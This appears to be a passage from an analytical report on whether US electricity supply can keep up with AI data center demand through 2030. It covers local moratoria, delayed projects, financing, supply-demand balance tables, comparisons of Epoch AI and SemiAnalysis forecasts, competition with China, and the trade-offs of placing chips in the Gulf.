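A moratorium is a temporary ban on new data center permits. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate counted more than ten new moratorium proposals in a single month, in states including Virginia, New York and Michigan, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). By April, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced moratorium bills, and at least four Indiana counties had enacted bans.

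Knuhtsen and colleagues think these measures have had little effect on capacity. None of the four Indiana counties had any data centers. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and the state had less than 5 MW planned. A ban in Virginia, the largest market, would affect capacity far more.

Opposition to individual projects has been more effective. Developers have withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states, often before a formal vote that other counties could cite. Most of these projects had no equipment on order, and the companies could try elsewhere.

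Developers still have many places to build. By April, Texas's grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large customers, over 87% of it for data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of the data center requests as speculative, which leaves roughly 46 GW in Texas alone. Local opposition would limit national capacity only if it spread to the places that now accept projects other communities refuse.

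### How many projects are late

Sightline warned in February that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late. Sightline found that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, while 5 GW was under construction. Projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so Sightline thought the 11 GW could still open in 2026 only if work sped up dramatically. It knew of only nine cancellations, and it expected 2026 to set a record for new capacity.

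The warning became more dramatic as it spread. On April 1, Bloomberg reported from Sightline's data that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Other outlets soon reported that half of American data centers faced delay or cancellation. In their June rebuttal, Knuhtsen and colleagues used satellite images and found that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they lease.

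Sightline's count looks incomplete. Sightline recorded nearly 6 GW of new data centers worldwide in 2025, but AI capacity alone grew by about 11 GW that year if it rose 60% to reach the roughly 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates for the end of the year. Some of the new chips went into existing buildings, which explains part of the gap.

SemiAnalysis has made only small revisions to its forecast, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. The firm sells that forecast, and its predictions for single projects can change a lot. In June it expected Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site for OpenAI, to get its first power in 2029 because of trouble with the gas pipeline. In September, Holbrook and colleagues at the firm expected the first gas in spring 2027.

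The two sides mostly count different projects. Sightline includes announced projects, many of which lack land, permits or customers, while SemiAnalysis leaves out those it considers unlikely. Other estimates also fall well below announced capacity. Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned capacity to come online, according to Martucci. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts over 200 GW of announcements worldwide but forecasts just over 100 GW of new capacity in the next five years.

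Late projects are weak evidence of a power shortage unless power caused the delay. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius promised the first 50 MW in four months and took 10 or 11. Some suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling equipment took much longer than putting up the building. Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, fell behind because of permits, bad weather and design changes for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Of the three delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe in most detail, only Project Jupiter's is mainly due to power.

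### Money

Hyperscalers plan to spend nearly $700 billion on data centers in 2026, according to TechInsights. Epoch AI uses a rough price of $30 billion per gigawatt, at which this would pay for about 23 GW. Some of the money will be spent in other countries or on replacing old equipment, so the American total would be lower.

Microsoft can pay for its share without borrowing. In the quarter it reported in July, its operations brought in $55.4 billion in cash, and it paid $35.8 billion for property and equipment. Smaller developers have a harder time, especially if they want their own power plant. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem: lenders want a committed customer, the customer wants a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer that date until it has money for equipment deposits.

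OpenAI is a particular risk because many sites depend on it. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that more than $150 billion of its contracts with Oracle depend on two sites with on-site power. OpenAI has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and earns a fraction of that, as a CNN interviewer pointed out to Nadella in July. Nadella did not deny that AI might be a bubble and said the boom would end badly unless it led to broad economic growth.

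Shares in AI companies fell in the autumn of 2026. Microsoft's latest results run only through September, so they do not show whether companies have since cut their plans. A cut would weaken the case for building abroad, because fewer data centers would need less power.

### A power balance for 2026 to 2030

The tables below compare the peak power that new American data centers would need with the power available to them. All figures are in gigawatts added since the end of 2025 and include cooling. The yearly paths are illustrative.

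The lower demand case adds 65 GW by the end of 2030, which is the top of the range of industry estimates that discount speculative projects. That would bring American data centers to about 100 GW in total. The higher case adds the 90 GW that utilities expect.

Each source of supply counts only what the others leave out:

- **Grid:** SemiAnalysis's forecast of new accredited capacity could serve about 94 GW of extra peak demand. Utilities expect other customers to take 76 GW of this, which leaves 18 GW for data centers. Solar panels, batteries and gas plants on the grid are already in this figure.
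- **On-site gas:** Holbrook and colleagues expect 3 GW of computing to run on it by the end of 2026, or about 4 GW with cooling. The low case then grows 60% a year, and the high case doubles every year. Gas plants on federal land belong here. Some of the initial 4 GW was already running in 2025, so the row slightly overstates the addition.
- **Flexible demand:** The Duke University study found about 20 GW of room in Texas and the Great Plains, where grid operators already offer service that they can interrupt. The low case uses a quarter of that, and the high case uses all of it plus 5 GW elsewhere.
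- **Nuclear:** The low case assumes that the grid forecast already includes the restarts and uprates. The high case assumes it includes none of them.
- **Off-grid solar:** The high case allows for about twenty sites of 100 MW.

| GW added since the end of 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, lower case | 9 | 20 | 33 | 48 | 65 |
| Demand, higher case | 12 | 27 | 45 | 66 | 90 |
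| Grid power left for data centers | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| On-site gas | 4 | 7–8 | 11–17 | 17–34 | 28–67 |
| Flexible demand | 0–1 | 1–5 | 2–10 | 3–17 | 5–25 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| Off-grid solar | 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| Total supply | 5–6 | 11–17 | 20–37 | 32–66 | 51–115 |

Subtracting demand from supply gives four possible balances.

| Supply and demand | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
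|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low supply, lower demand | −4 | −9 | −13 | −16 | −14 |
| Low supply, higher demand | −7 | −16 | −25 | −34 | −39 |
| High supply, lower demand | −3 | −3 | +4 | +18 | +50 |
| High supply, higher demand | −6 | −10 | −8 | 0 | +25 |

Power is short in 2026 and 2027 in every case, but finished data centers can still get electricity. Utilities have continued to connect them while regions such as PJM fall below their target reserves. A region can run below its target for a while, but the risk of blackouts rises as the deficit grows.

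After 2027, whether power supply meets demand depends mainly on on-site gas. If every other source stays at its low value, on-site gas has to grow about 78% a year to meet the lower demand by 2030, and double every year to meet the higher demand. Flexible demand at its high value would also close the gap in the lower-demand case, even if gas grows slowly, but not in the higher-demand case. Neither nuclear power nor off-grid solar changes whether supply meets demand in any of the four cases.

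The forecast for other customers matters almost as much as the gas forecast. If homes, factories and other users added 38 GW instead of 76 GW, the grid would have another 38 GW for data centers. With low supply, that would turn the 2030 deficit into a 24 GW surplus at the lower level of data center demand and nearly eliminate it at the higher level.

Demand could fall outside both cases. TechInsights' worldwide forecast implies about 50 GW of new American capacity if half of the total is in the United States, and even the low supply case would cover that. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to more than 10 GW in 2027. If all of that growth were in the United States, it would account for at least 40% of demand through 2027 in the lower case.

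SemiAnalysis's forecast is much higher still, at about 236 GW over the five years if its figures are yearly additions. The high supply case would meet less than half of that. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the buildout would cost about $7 trillion, including $2.5 trillion in the final year, which is more than three times what hyperscalers plan to spend worldwide in 2026. Companies could run out of money or chips before they run out of power.

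### Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis on the power shortage

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that power problems would probably add months, not years, to construction. It expected American AI data centers to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, but thought gas, solar and flexible demand could together meet demand of even 100 GW. It attributed America's flat electricity supply to decades of flat demand, and noted that electricity prices had barely outpaced inflation over the previous twenty years.

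Epoch AI's total leaves out growth in other customers' demand, which would use much of the new solar and gas capacity on the grid. Its account of turbine supply is also out of date, since a new customer may now have to wait until after 2030 for a large turbine. But companies have bought other generating equipment instead, as Epoch AI predicted.

SemiAnalysis is much more pessimistic about the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe on-site power as the only way for the largest buyers to get enough electricity. Companies ask for on-site plants to start in 2027 or 2028, while promised grid connections often slip toward 2030. A company that relied on the grid alone could lose two or three years.

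Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree on most questions that matter for siting once on-site power is counted. SemiAnalysis expects a record American buildout every year despite grid constraints, and companies would not have to build abroad under either forecast. The two disagree about the size of demand and about flexible demand, which Epoch AI thinks could provide tens of gigawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis agree about the potential but doubt that the commercial and regulatory obstacles will be resolved soon.

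The balance above gives a rough test of Epoch AI's conclusion of "months, not years". With low supply, the power available to data centers at the end of 2030 meets the demand of about 10 months earlier in the lower demand case and about 20 months earlier in the higher one. With high supply, it meets demand at that date in both cases. The conclusion holds in three of the four cases and fails if demand is high and on-site gas grows slowly.

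The evidence on chips suggests that processors and memory are the more likely limit on national capacity through 2027, because they are at least as scarce as power and harder to replace, even though some companies are waiting for buildings. From 2028, new chip factories could make power the limit again, unless on-site gas generation keeps growing quickly or investors cut spending first.

### Keeping pace with China

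Premise 6 is that the United States would lose its lead in AI without the missing capacity. Supporters often point to China, whose electricity supply has grown greatly over the last four decades. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used this argument in November 2025 when he said China would win the AI race.

Epoch AI accepts that China can build power faster but thinks this advantage matters less than it seems to. China is short of advanced AI chips, and those it has are less capable. If chips are what limits China's computing capacity, building more power plants won't increase it. Abundant power helps China use less efficient chips, which need more electricity, but it still has to make or import enough of them.

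China's advantage in power would matter more if it solved its chip shortage while American companies still lacked power. That could happen, but power in the Gulf would be a small part of the response. The 6 GW that SemiAnalysis forecast for the whole Middle East by 2030 is less than half of the smaller 2030 deficit in the table. Faster growth in on-site gas or flexible demand would do more to protect the American lead.

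### When a chip sent to the Gulf adds capacity

As long as chips are the binding constraint, a chip installed in Abu Dhabi adds to total capacity only if it would otherwise have sat idle. A delay at one building in Ohio doesn't show that its chips would go unused, because the owner can send them to another site or rent space in one. That would happen only if no American site had room for them.

Even then, the gain may be temporary. If an American data center is six months late, chips sent to a finished one in Abu Dhabi can start running six months sooner. But if chips are still scarce when the American data center opens, it will stand empty, and the company will have moved its computing abroad for only six months of extra use.

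The agreement with the UAE reduces the benefit for American companies because G42 keeps 20% of the chips it imports. If a batch of 100 chips with 48 months of useful life goes to the UAE, 80 of them serve American companies, for a total of 3,840 chip-months. The full batch would provide the same total in the United States if it started running 9.6 months late. The Gulf is therefore the better choice for American capacity only if the chips would sit idle in the United States for longer than that. In practice the break-even delay is somewhat shorter, because chips earn the most when they are new.
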